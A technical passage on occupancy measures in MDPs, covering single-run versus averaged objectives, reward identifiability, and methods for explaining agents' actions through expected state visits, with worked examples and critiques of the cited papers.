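The robot that explores by maximising entropy had an objective that was nonlinear in its occupancies. With such objectives, it matters whether one scores the average of many runs or each run separately. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, define the two scores as follows. Let d̂ be the normalised discounted visits in K runs, averaged over those runs, and let f be a cost that depends on them. Then

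f_K(π) = E[ f(d̂) ]  and  f_∞(π) = f(E[d̂]) = f(d).

f_K is the expected cost when someone judges the agent on K runs. f_∞ is the cost of the agent's expected occupancies, which f_K approaches as K grows. The two are equal if f is linear, and f_K is at least as large as f_∞ if f is convex.

For the lever machine, let the cost be the sum of the squared shares of the two levers. The cost is lowest, at 0.5, when the agent uses both equally.

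| Agent | Cost of expected occupancies | Expected cost of one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-toss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many-toss | 0.5 | 0.526 |
| Alternates, starting with left | 0.501 | 0.501 |

The size of the gap depends on how much the runs vary. Santos and colleagues prove that

f_K(π) − f_∞(π) ≥ (c / 2K) Σₛ,ₐ Var[d̂₁(s, a)],

where d̂₁ is the value of d̂ for a single run and c measures how strongly f curves. In the lever example c is 2 and the bound is exact. The gap is 0.5/K for the one-toss agent and about 0.026/K for the many-toss agent. Judged on ten runs at a time, the one-toss agent has an expected cost of 0.55.

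They also give an upper bound. Suppose f changes by at most L times the total change in the shares. With n states, m actions and K runs of H steps, the measured cost differs from f_∞ by at most

L ( √(2nm log(2H/δ) / K) + 2γᴴ )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Longer runs shrink only the second term, so the remaining error has to come down through more runs. The bound is cautious. For the levers, with 1,000 runs of 50 steps and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.37, although the cost can only range from 0.5 to 1.

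Santos and colleagues show that the gap disappears in infinitely long runs only in some cases, which qualifies a suggestion by Mutti and colleagues (2023) that it would disappear in such runs. For undiscounted long-run shares, it disappears under every stationary policy if the environment is unichain and f is bounded and continuous. It can remain if different runs end up in different groups of states.

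Their experiments on three small problems agree with this. As γ approached 1, the gap closed in the two problems where the tested policy led to a single group of states, and stayed open in the third, where it led to two. After they added a small chance of moving from any state to any other, it closed in all three. With γ below 1 there was still a gap, even for infinitely long runs. (The one-toss agent would keep its gap at γ = 1 too. The lever machine is unichain, but the agent's policy isn't stationary.)

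### Agents built for a single run

The alternating agent does better than the many-toss agent on a single run because it makes up for its previous pull. No stationary policy on this machine can get below 0.526. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that even with a convex objective, in some problems policies that use the time beat all stationary ones, and policies that use the full history beat all those that use only the state and the time.

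The method adds a running table of discounted visits to the agent's state. The cost then depends only on the final table, so ordinary planning methods apply. Stopping after H steps adds at most 8Lγᴴ to the gap between the agent's cost and the best possible cost, or about 0.0002L at γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

At γ = 0.9, the running table also records the order of events. Totals of 1.81 for left and 0.9 for right can only come from the sequence left, right, left. Santos and colleagues state that tables and histories always correspond one to one, but there are exceptions. At γ ≈ 0.618, where γ + γ² = 1, left-right-right and right-left-left give the same totals. These exceptions don't affect the method, because the cost depends only on the totals. Information about order is usually lost through averaging over runs rather than through discounting.

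Finding the best policy for a single run is computationally hard in general. Santos and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy can keep the expected cost below a given threshold is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In their proof, the agent passes through a series of states and chooses in each whether to add a number to a total. The cost is the squared distance between the total and a target, so finding a policy with zero cost means solving the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

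They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which needs a simulator to try many possible continuations before each action. It beat the best policy for expected occupancies in eight of nine test settings and tied in the other. On a task of exploring a frozen lake, for example, the average cost was 0.40 with tree search and 0.48 with that policy. The averages come from ten runs per setting.

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) considers the whole distribution of costs across runs. In its opening example, a robot must explore three rooms evenly but may break down on the way to the third. One policy takes the risk, and its runs turn out either well or badly. Another moves between the two safe rooms and gets the same middling result every time.

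To choose between such policies, they use the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(βz)], where z is the cost of a run. When β is near zero, this is almost the average cost, and a larger β gives more weight to high-cost runs. A policy that costs 0 in 90% of runs and 1 in the rest has a risk of about 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 10. A policy that always costs 0.3 has a risk of 0.3 at any β, so it is worse than the first policy at β = 1 and better at β = 10.

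In one experiment, an agent explored a grid where it could get stuck on difficult ground. With β = 0.001, its average cost over 128 runs was 0.167 and its worst was 0.93. With β = 1,000, the average rose to 0.30, but the worst fell to 0.48. A map of average visits showed that the cautious agent (β = 1,000) kept to one corner and the bolder one covered the grid more evenly. The map did not show that the bolder agent spent long periods stuck in some runs.

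### States the agent never reaches

Suppose the lever machine has an alarm that has never gone off, and two many-toss agents differ only in that one would stop pulling if it went off and the other would carry on. The agents have identical occupancies and assign the same probability to every run, so collecting more runs won't distinguish them.

Laroche and colleagues treat the policy's choices in states with zero occupancy as unimportant, because the agent will almost surely never visit those states. This is reasonable for predicting return in an unchanged environment, but an owner may want an explanation because the environment could change.

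The owner can answer the question by intervening, either by setting off the alarm in a test or by starting the agent in a state it doesn't normally reach. If the policy is a neural network that uses only the current state, the owner can also feed it a description of the state and read off the action probabilities. One test may not be enough for an agent with memory, which might respond to the alarm differently after fifty pulls than after one.

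Behaviour late in a run is almost as hard to see. An agent that tosses a coin for the first 50 pulls and then pulls left forever has occupancies of 5.03 for left and 4.97 for right. Even with 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.04, so the difference from the many-toss agent would probably go unnoticed. Unweighted records would make the difference obvious if they continued past step 50.

### From visits to aims

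A robot that always goes on from the workshop spends 81% of its discounted time in the dock, but this is weak evidence that it values the dock, because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all of these functions and identifies their large number as a key difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from behaviour.

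When reward depends only on the current state, an action is optimal if no other action leads to next states with a higher expected value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this by cancelling the current reward, which is the same for every action. The values are V = Mr, where M is the successor representation for the policy, so each comparison is a linear condition on the rewards. The robot has only one choice, in the workshop, and going on is optimal when V(D) ≥ V(H). Written out, this is

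1.9 r(D) ≥ r(H) + 0.9 r(W).

Many different rewards satisfy it:

| Reward in H, W, D | What the robot would be doing |
| --- | --- |
| 0, −1, 1 | earning reward in the dock |
| 0, −1, 0 | avoiding the workshop |
| 0, 1, 1 | earning reward in the workshop and the dock |
| −3, −3, −1 | staying where the penalty is smallest |
| 0, 0, 0 | nothing in particular |

Under the fourth reward, the robot spends most of its time in a place where it loses a point on every step. The reward in the last row is zero everywhere, so it fits any behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under such a reward.

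These inferences also assume that the agent is optimal. Policy A sometimes goes on and sometimes goes back, which is optimal only if the two sides of the condition are equal. The robot's actual reward, (0, −1, 1), gives 1.9 on one side and −0.9 on the other. An owner who assumed that policy A was optimal would therefore rule out the true reward but still accept a reward of zero in every state.

Watching the robot in several environments can narrow the possibilities, as long as its rewards stay the same and it has had a chance to learn or plan for each environment. If the robot could stay in the hall but still went to the dock, its owner could rule out the second row, since a robot that was only avoiding the workshop would stay put. If the dock had a switch that ended the run with no further reward, and the robot left it alone, the owner could rule out the fourth row. Adding environments can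 never rule out zero reward in this way, because zero reward makes every choice optimal in all of them.

A more specific model of how the agent chooses can help with that. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents with entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. The probability of an action then rises smoothly with its Q-value, and the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between their Q-values. These Q-values include the reward for random choices later in the run. Going back from the workshop leads to more such choices, while going on leads to the dock, which offers none. With zero reward and γ = 0.9, the robot would go back about 76% of the time. If this model of choice is right, a robot that nearly always went on would be strong evidence against zero reward.

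*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several common kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between runs, leave the reward partly undetermined even in unlimited amounts. It also examines how this ambiguity affects tasks that use the inferred reward. In the robot's present building, going straight to the dock is optimal under every row of the table, so the choice of row makes little difference. But if the owner used the second row to train a new robot that could stay in the hall, that robot would learn never to leave the hall.

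## Explaining an action by the states it leads to

People who run a planning system usually know its reward function, because someone had to write it down, but they often can't see why the system recommends one action over another. Telling them that the action has the highest Q-value is accurate but unhelpful. A Q-value is a sum of expected visits to states, each multiplied by the state's reward, so an explanation can show those visits instead of the Q-value itself.

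When the robot is in the workshop, its expected discounted visits from then on depend on its first move. The figures below assume that it goes straight to the dock whenever it is in the workshop after that move.

| First move | Hall | Workshop | Dock | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On to the dock | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Back to the hall | 0.9 | 1.81 | 7.29 | 5.48 |

Going on is better because it brings more time in the dock and avoids a second penalty in the workshop. The whole table can serve as the explanation when there are only three places, but with millions of states, some method has to select the few visits worth mentioning. And if the agent learned its Q-values from limited experience, its choice may not be based on the true visits.

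### Scenarios and sentence templates

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, addressed the problem of selection. Their main example is a course adviser for computer science undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. In each of their last three terms, students choose two electives from a list of seven, which makes 21 possible pairs. They have to pass all six electives and cover three subject areas. The transition probabilities come from the records of 14,000 students.

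A state in this problem is a combination of variables, so the MDP is called factored. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, an earlier paper by Khan, Poupart and Black on the same adviser, lists the variables as a grade for each course (good, pass, fail or not taken), the student's overall average, and running records of the courses completed, the areas covered and the terms left. The 2009 version has 117.4 million states.

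Because there are so many states, Khan and colleagues group them into scenarios. A scenario fixes some variables and leaves the others open. For example, the scenario "six courses completed by the final term" includes every state that fits this description, whatever the student's grades. A scenario's occupancy is the sum of the occupancies of its states, for a run starting from the student's current state.

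The system then fills in one of three sentence templates with the name of the action, the scenario and its occupancy λ.

| Template | When the system uses it |
| --- | --- |
| This is the only action likely to take you to the scenario about λ times, which is higher than any other action | λ is at least twice the next highest |
| This action is likely to take you to the scenario about λ times, which is as high as any other action | λ is the highest, but by less than that |
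| This action is likely to take you to the scenario about λ times | neither of the above |

The first two templates also have versions for scenarios that the action makes unusually rare. The factor of two is adjustable, and it can produce misleading sentences. For example, the robot's 9 discounted visits to the dock are more than the 7.29 it would get by going back, but not twice as many. The system would therefore use the second template, and a reader could easily conclude that going back is just as good for spending time in the dock.

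The earlier paper used the probability of ever reaching a rewarding scenario, and a fixed order of preference to choose among its templates. Unlike such probabilities, occupancies determine the expected return, so one can check how much of an action's value a set of sentences accounts for.

### The smallest sufficient set

One true sentence may not be enough to justify an action. For example, a poor choice of courses could still be the best way to cover three areas, and the system could fill in a template saying so. Khan and colleagues therefore require the smallest set of terms that proves the recommended action is at least as good as every other.

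Each scenario i with reward rᵢ contributes a term λᵢrᵢ to the value of the recommended action. If an explanation E includes only some of these terms, the method assumes the worst about the rest and gives them the lowest possible reward, r_min. The value that the explanation guarantees is then

V_E = Σ_{i in E} λᵢ rᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} λᵢ r_min.

The explanation is sufficient if V_E is at least as large as the Q-value of every other action. (Khan and colleagues also write the condition with a strict inequality, but no explanation could meet that version if two actions tied for best.) Adding term i to the explanation raises V_E by

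λᵢ (rᵢ − r_min),

which they call the gain of the term. The procedure sorts the terms by gain and adds them from the top until V_E reaches the value of the next best action. The result has the fewest possible terms, because no other set of the same size has a larger total gain.

For the robot, r_min is −1. An explanation with no terms would guarantee 10 × (−1) = −10. The dock's term has a gain of 9 × 2 = 18, which raises the guarantee to 8. Since 8 is more than 5.48, the visits to the dock alone are a sufficient explanation.

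One term for each of the 117.4 million states would be too many to handle, so Khan and colleagues use one term for each value of each reward variable. The course adviser has two reward variables, one for each degree requirement, and each has two values, so there are at most four terms. When there are several reward variables, each can have its own r_min.

### A course recommendation, worked through

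In *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, a talk on the same system, Poupart, Khan and Black (2010) gave an example with a reward of 100 for each requirement the student meets and nothing for each one missed.

| | Recommended pair | Next best pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of completing six courses | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Frequency of covering three areas | 0.95 | 0.68 |
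| Expected return | 162 | 93 |

The lowest reward is 0, so the gains are 95 for covering the areas and 67 for completing the courses. The areas come first, and their 95 already exceeds 93. The minimal sufficient explanation is therefore just that the recommended pair is likely to lead to three covered areas about 0.95 times. These frequencies are also probabilities, because the adviser gives its rewards only once, at the end of the third term, and doesn't discount them. Poupart and colleagues showed students a version that used percentages.

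I don't think this sentence gives the student the best reason. The recommended pair improves the chance of covering the areas by 27 percentage points and the chance of completing the courses by 42, so most of its advantage comes from the requirement that the explanation leaves out. The procedure leaves it out because it ranks terms by their contribution to the value of the recommended action and ignores their contribution to the value of the alternative. The chosen term is enough to prove that the action is better, but the two actions may differ more on another term.

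A student can't check the proof either, since the sentence contains neither the reward of 100 nor the rival's 93. Khan and colleagues leave out such numbers deliberately, because utilities usually reflect preferences and don't correspond to anything tangible like money or time. They say sufficiency mainly helps designers debug a model, while minimality helps the people who receive the advice.

Designers can multiply all rewards by a positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, without changing which terms the procedure selects. Adding a constant shifts the guarantee and the value of every rival by the same amount, because the occupancies have the same total under every action. Reward shaping, however, can change the selection. With a potential of 10 in the dock, the robot's explanation needs two terms instead of one.

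The proof also assumes that the model is correct. In a later summary, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge that they can't justify the transition or reward functions. If the records of 14,000 students gave a wrong estimate of how hard a course is, the explanation would repeat the mistake.

### Handwashing prompts

The second example is a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands. Khan and colleagues adapted it from an existing model and assumed that the true state is always observable. The adapted model has 207,360 states, a horizon of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. The explanations are for a nurse or carer checking whether a prompt makes sense.

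In one case, the system recommended doing nothing and explained in two terms that this action was likely to lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times. A carer would probably misread both figures. Over 100 steps, the discount weights add up to 19.9, so 12.71 is 64% of the discounted total, not a count of steps. The 0.71 is not necessarily a 71% chance of success, since an event that is certain to happen exactly once, seven steps from now, has a discounted frequency of 0.70. Khan and colleagues concede that users may need to be told about the discount factor if a figure looks odd.

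Most explanations were short. Those for the course adviser needed one term in 134 of the 182 tested states and two in the other 48. Handwashing explanations had up to 19 possible terms, but none needed more than six across 382 random starting states.

| Terms needed for handwashing | Number of states | Average value of next best action, relative to the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 142 | 0.51 |
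| 3 | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.69 |

Explanations tend to be longer when the best two actions are close in value, because the value they guarantee must then be closer to the full value of the best action. A long explanation therefore suggests that the choice matters less. Once the best policy and second-best action had been computed, generating an explanation on a laptop of the time took about one second for course advising and four seconds for handwashing. The handwashing model is smaller, but its reward function is more complicated.

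### What students thought of the explanations

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five recommendations each, three explained by the system and two by human advisers. This gave 111 ratings of the system's explanations. Students understood the explanation without further information in 59% of the ratings, believed it was accurate in 76%, and got extra information from it that helped with the decision in 71%. But in 69% they wanted to know more, most often about matters outside the model, such as personal interests, career plans and course difficulty.

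The students also compared the two kinds of explanation.

| | System only | Adviser only | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most convincing | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| Most trustworthy | 16% | 38% | 46% |
| Easiest to understand | 3% | 65% | 32% |

Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. This shows that the explanations can persuade people, but not that they help people make better decisions. Testing that would have required some bad recommendations, to see whether the explanations helped students reject them. The 111 ratings also came from only 37 people, all in one department.

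Many students asked why the recommended pair was better than the one they wanted, which the system did not explain. Khan and colleagues extended it to show the minimal set of terms for the recommended action, followed by the same terms for the student's choice. In the example above, this would show 0.95 against 0.68 for the areas, but it would still omit the larger difference, in the chance of completing six courses.

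### Explaining by the next decision

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, at the University of Kentucky, built their own adviser and explained its recommendations differently. Their paper, *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the approach of Khan and colleagues as "most coverage" because it accounts for at least a minimum amount of the reward. They preferred true statements that would be "most convincing" to a student. They argued that people reason badly about probabilities and give extra weight to what happens soon, so the adviser's explanations leave out visit frequencies and focus on the next decision.

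The course-advising system computes the value of taking one action this term and another next term, then following the best policy. For each course the student might take next term, it counts how many alternatives to the recommended course would be better preparation, and it mentions the courses with the lowest counts. In one example, it recommends a course in program design. No alternative prepares the student better for software engineering or discrete mathematics, and only one does for algorithms. The system therefore writes that program design "will best prepare you" for the first two and will also prepare the student for the third.

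A second part of the explanation comes from the grades of 955 past students. It might state that students with an A or B in calculus are more likely to get an A or B in the recommended course. A later version, described by Dodson, Mattei and colleagues (2013) in *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes*, produces such explanations interactively. The group also added an estimate of how many semesters past students needed to reach a given goal.

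In *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, Mattei, Dodson and colleagues surveyed 65 students in introductory computing courses, 130 in introductory psychology courses and 10 advisers. Respondents read the system's advice to two fictional students, one doing well and one struggling. About three-quarters of the computing group and 80% of the psychology group considered preparation for later courses, the results of past students, or both important when choosing. Fewer than 8% of the computing students and none of the psychology students wanted more numbers and statistics.

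The advisers were less enthusiastic. They gave the advice a median of 4 out of 5 for correctness but only 3 for clarity, and seven of the ten said they would rarely or never use the system or recommend it. Seven also ranked comparison with past students as the least important part of advising, although many students wanted it. Dodson and colleagues had planned to test their approach against one based on coverage, but Mattei and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results therefore support the choice of topics but do not show that these explanations work better than ones based on visit frequencies.

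Choosing reasons because they are convincing is also risky, since "It prepares you for software engineering" can be true of a course but account for little of its advantage over the others. Khan and colleagues at least require the terms they select to add up to more than the value of the next best action.

### Recording what the learner expected

All these explanations start from a model of the environment and a policy that is optimal in it. An agent trained by Q-learning may have neither, and some of its Q-values may be wrong. When such an agent makes a strange choice, an explanation should show what the agent had learned to expect, which may be quite different from what would really happen.

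Yau and colleagues answer this question with a second table that the agent fills in while it learns. Their symbol for this belief map is H, but H already stands for the hall, so call it B. For each state s and action a, B(s, a) is itself a table, with one entry for every state–action pair the agent might visit later. After a step from s to s′, Q-learning and the belief map make these updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

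B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ B(s′, a*) − B(s, a) ]

In both lines, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and zeros everywhere else. The second line replaces the reward in the first with a count of visits. It differs from the usual successor representation update mainly in being tied to the Q-table. Both tables use the same steps, learning rate and a*, so whatever distorts the Q-values also distorts the map.

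If both tables start at zero, the map accounts for the Q-values exactly at every moment of training. Write B(s, a)·R for the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. Before training, B(s, a)·R and Q(s, a) are both zero. Now suppose that they agree everywhere before some update. After it,

new B(s, a)·R = (1 − α) B(s, a)·R + α [ r(s, a) + γ B(s′, a*)·R ]

= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a*) ]

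= new Q(s, a).

So they agree after every update. The printed proof drops γ from one line, but the result still holds. The argument requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state and action. It also works for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and so needs two maps, and for Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the returns of complete runs. If the map starts with random entries, the equality may fail at first, though Yau and colleagues say the map still converges to the true visits.

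The agreement holds even when the Q-values are bad. Suppose the robot starts learning with α = 0.5, goes from the hall to the workshop to the dock, and its owner stops it on arrival. The Q-value for going on to the dock is now −0.5. The robot has never tried going back, so the Q-value for that move is still 0, and the robot rates it as the better move.

The reason is visible in the map but not in the −0.5. The map contains half a visit to the workshop and none to the dock, because the robot has not yet taken a step from the dock. A map with one visit to the workshop and half a visit to the dock would also give −0.5, but it would correspond to a different stage of learning. The map's total is only 0.5, compared with 10 for a fully trained map, so nearly all of the robot's discounted future is still missing from its Q-value.

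### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three standard problems. The first was simplified blackjack, in which the player takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick"), and loses by going over 21. Since the result of a hand is random, they added states for going bust, winning, tying and losing, which makes the reward a fixed function of the state. After 500,000 hands, the map for hitting on a total of 10 against a dealer's 7 showed the agent continuing to take cards until it had a high total. Expected visits peaked at 20 because many cards are worth ten.

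Yau and colleagues compared this kind of well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands. With a total of 7 against a dealer's 5, the under-trained agent's map showed too many visits to the bust state after a hit. They say this is why it tended to stick early. No single card can take a total of 7 over 21, so the excess must come from later draws. Simulating the agent's play would show that it sticks early, but not the mistaken expectation behind that choice.

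The second problem, cartpole, is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 combinations of ranges. The cart's motion isn't random, so every simulation from the same exact start follows the same path. The belief map was more spread out than that path. They attribute this to the agent's coarse view of the cart, which can't distinguish between many exact positions that lead to different futures.

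In the taxi problem, an agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and takes them to a destination. At the start of a trip the map showed several possible routes on top of one another, including both the way to the passenger and the way back. As the trip went on, these collapsed into the single shortest path to the goal. (The paper gives γ as 1 for the tabular taxi agent, while its supplement gives 0.9, so readers can't be sure how strongly the maps discount distant squares.)

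Yau and colleagues checked numerically that the maps reproduced the Q-values. They judged how useful the maps were as explanations by looking at them and didn't run a user study.

### Contrasting two actions

Subtracting one map from another shows how the expected future changes with the first action. For a fully trained robot in the workshop, going on instead of going back changes the expected visits by −0.9 in the hall, −0.81 in the workshop and +1.71 in the dock. Multiplied by the rewards, these changes add up to 2.52, the difference between the two Q-values. The same subtraction would show the student who asked about another pair of courses that the chance of completing six courses changes the most.

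In the taxi problem, contrasting the best and second-best actions sometimes revealed two routes of equal length. In another case, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi where it was.

These contrasts depend on the agent, as a Cartpole example in the supplement shows. It compares moving left and right in the same numbered state for two agents. For the agent trained by a Monte Carlo method, moving right offered more stability and moving left risked drifting to the edge. For the agent trained by Q-learning, moving right led towards possible failure and moving left was safer. Both explanations could be correct because the agents act differently afterwards, but someone who read only one might mistake it for a general fact about balancing a pole.

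### Can one recover the expected visits after training?

Yau and colleagues claim that one can't add this kind of explanation afterwards. They state in a theorem that if an MDP has several optimal policies, "it is not possible to produce a post-hoc interpretation due to value ambiguity". Their proof is an example with two paths.

An agent starts in s₀ and moves either up to s₁ or down to s₂, with no reward. From s₁, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. From s₂, these rewards are reversed. The run then ends, and rewards are not discounted. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the value of s₀ is 2 whichever path the agent intends to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from this value which states the agent expects to visit. They add that it would be a mistake to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

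The example shows that a value can't identify a path, but someone who knows the transitions can still recover the path after training. For each possible first move, they can read the later moves from the Q-table and so find which states the agent will visit. If the agent moves up to s₁, its Q-values there are 2 for up and 1 for down, so it will go up again. The agent's rule for breaking ties determines which first move it makes.

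The visits can't be recovered from Q-values because Q-values don't include information about transitions. This is true even without ties. The robot has only one optimal move from the workshop, yet its Q-values don't show how long it will stay in the dock. With the policy and a transition matrix, an owner can solve the balance equation for any starting state and first action, even long after training has ended.

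That calculation gives the visits that will happen, while the belief map gives the visits the learner had come to expect. For the under-trained blackjack agent, using the true rules of the game would give the correct chance of going bust after a hit, so the owner wouldn't see the error that explains the agent's play.

An owner could also rebuild the map after training by replaying the training steps, because each update depends only on the observed step, the learning rate and the current Q-values. This requires a record of every step in order, along with the settings and the starting tables.

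| What the owner has | What the owner can work out |
| --- | --- |
| Q-values only | the preferred action in each state, but not where it leads |
| The policy and the transition matrix | the visits that will happen |
| The policy and a chance to run the agent | an estimate of those visits |
| A complete, ordered record of training | the visits the learner expected |

The theorem holds for an owner who has only Q-values, but it is too strong as a general claim about explanations after training. Although this weakens the practical advice, anyone who may later want to know what an agent expected should still keep either a belief map or the data needed to rebuild one.

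### Belief maps with neural networks

Most current agents use neural networks instead of tables, and for these agents the map and the Q-values no longer agree exactly. Yau and colleagues explain that the first step of the induction fails because networks start with random weights. The second step also fails when separate networks learn Q and B, because each update changes a network's predictions in many states at once and nothing makes the two networks change in matching ways.

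*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau et al., 2020) trains two deep networks on cartpole and taxi, one for the Q-values and one for the map of expected discounted state visits. For taxi, the contrasts between actions were fuzzier than with tables but suggested similar intentions. The paper warns that a map from a deep network could attribute the wrong intention to an agent and lead people to make harmful corrections. The agent's owner can check the map by multiplying it by the rewards, summing the results and comparing the total with the Q-value. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the map, but a small one wouldn't prove it right, because many different maps give the same total.

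The size of the belief map is another difficulty. A taxi agent with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 state–action pairs, so a complete map has nine million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting visits to a shorter list of human concepts instead. A chess program might then explain a move by showing that it leads to a pinned knight later.

### Expected rewards at each future step

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, splits a Q-value by time, which avoids listing states. The method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, trains an agent to predict the reward it expects at each of the next N steps instead of a single total. Towers shows the next 40 expected rewards in several Atari games, including Breakout and Space Invaders.

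For the robot in the workshop, the discounted rewards after each first move would begin like this:

| Step | On to the dock | Back to the hall | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |

The two columns are the same after step 2, so the whole difference of 2.52 arises in the first two steps. The sequence of rewards shows this timing, which the map of visits doesn't, but it doesn't show where the robot will be. The two paths in Yau and colleagues' example would look identical in it, because the rewards on each are 0 and then 2.

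Towers also retrains finished agents to make these predictions, and offers other explanations that leave the agent unchanged. These show videos of similar decisions from the agent's past and what followed. For people without technical knowledge, a large language model briefly summarizes the expected rewards in writing.

In the second of Towers's two user surveys, 100 participants had to work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the game Ms Pacman, using only an explanation of its decisions. Unlike the ratings in the Waterloo study, this task has correct answers, so the survey could test whether an explanation helped people understand the agent as well as whether they liked the explanation. Participants preferred explanations based on future outcomes to those from the two baseline methods, and identified the goal significantly more often with the outcome-based explanations.

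## Comparing two policies before and after a chosen state

Someone choosing between two policies can compute the expected return of each and take the higher one. Let policy B be the policy that always goes back from the workshop to the hall. Policy A has an expected return of 5.29 and policy B has −4.74, so replacing A with B would lower the expected return by 10.03. These totals don't show where the difference arises, and the robot's owner may also want to know when in a run the choice of policy starts to matter.

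Lee developed a method for this comparison in a Brown University dissertation supervised by Michael Littman. It extends the occupancy explanations of Khan and colleagues from a single action to a whole policy. The agent follows policy A until it first reaches a chosen state. The method then compares what happens if the agent continues with A to what happens if it switches to policy B for the rest of the run. The explanation focuses on the state where switching reduces the return the most.

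### Splitting the visits at the first arrival

Write s* for the chosen state and T for the time when a run first reaches it, with T infinite if the run never does. Lee calls the visits up to and including that moment the anterior occupancy, and the later visits the posterior occupancy. Counting from time 0, they are

ρ⁻(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and t ≤ T)

ρ⁺(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and t > T).

The first visit to s* itself belongs to the anterior part, and so does every visit in a run that never reaches s*. (Lee starts counting at time 1, as in K, but puts the boundary in the same place.)

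An agent that has not yet gone beyond its first arrival at s* must have come from some other state. The anterior occupancy therefore satisfies the balance equation with arrivals from s* left out:

ρ⁻(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s ≠ s*} P(s, s′) ρ⁻(s).

The posterior visits begin with the step out of s* and then continue in the usual way:

ρ⁺(s′) = γ P(s*, s′) ρ⁻(s*) + γ Σₛ P(s, s′) ρ⁺(s).

Here the first term does the work of a start distribution. Repeated sweeps solve both equations, as they do for the undivided occupancy.

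Adding the two equations shows that ρ⁻ + ρ⁺ = ρ. The first equation omits arrivals from s*, but the first term of the second equation includes them, so the sum ρ⁻ + ρ⁺ satisfies the ordinary balance equation, whose only solution is ρ.

Now split the robot's visits at the workshop. Every run starts in the hall and goes straight to the workshop, so the anterior occupancies are 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the workshop and 0 for the dock. If the robot stays with policy A, the posterior equations are

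ρ⁺(H) = 0.405 + 0.45 ρ⁺(W)

ρ⁺(W) = 0.9 ρ⁺(H)

ρ⁺(D) = 0.405 + 0.45 ρ⁺(W) + 0.9 ρ⁺(D).

The 0.405 is 0.9 × ½ × 0.9, the discounted chance of each move out of the workshop on the first visit. If the robot switches to policy B, the anterior part is unchanged because the robot was still following A then. Only the transition matrix in the posterior equations changes. The first equation becomes ρ⁺(H) = 0.81 + 0.9 ρ⁺(W), and the robot no longer visits the dock.

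| Visits | Hall | Workshop | Dock | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the first arrival in the workshop | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Afterwards, staying with A | 0.68 | 0.61 | 6.81 | 8.1 |
| Afterwards, switching to B | 4.26 | 3.84 | 0 | 8.1 |

The first two rows add up to policy A's occupancies, (1.68, 1.51, 6.81). The last two rows have the same total, so B spends less time in the dock by exactly the extra time it spends in the hall and the workshop.

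### Impact

The impact of s* is the expected return that the agent loses by switching there:

I(s*) = Σₛ r(s) [ρ⁺_A(s) − ρ⁺_B(s)].

The anterior rewards are the same in both futures, so they cancel. After first reaching the workshop, the robot earns 6.81 − 0.61 = 6.19 with policy A (calculated before rounding) and −3.84 with policy B, so the impact is 6.19 − (−3.84) = 10.03.

There is a shorter way to get this number. When the agent first reaches s*, the rest of the run is like a new run that starts there, except that every reward has an extra weight of γᵀ. The expected value of the rest is V_A(s*) under policy A and V_B(s*) under policy B. Since the time of arrival doesn't depend on which of them comes next, averaging over runs gives

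I(s*) = E[γᵀ] × [V_A(s*) − V_B(s*)],

where γᵀ counts as zero in runs that never reach s*. For the workshop, the expected discount is 0.9 and the value gap is 5.882 − (−5.263) = 11.15, and their product is again 10.03.

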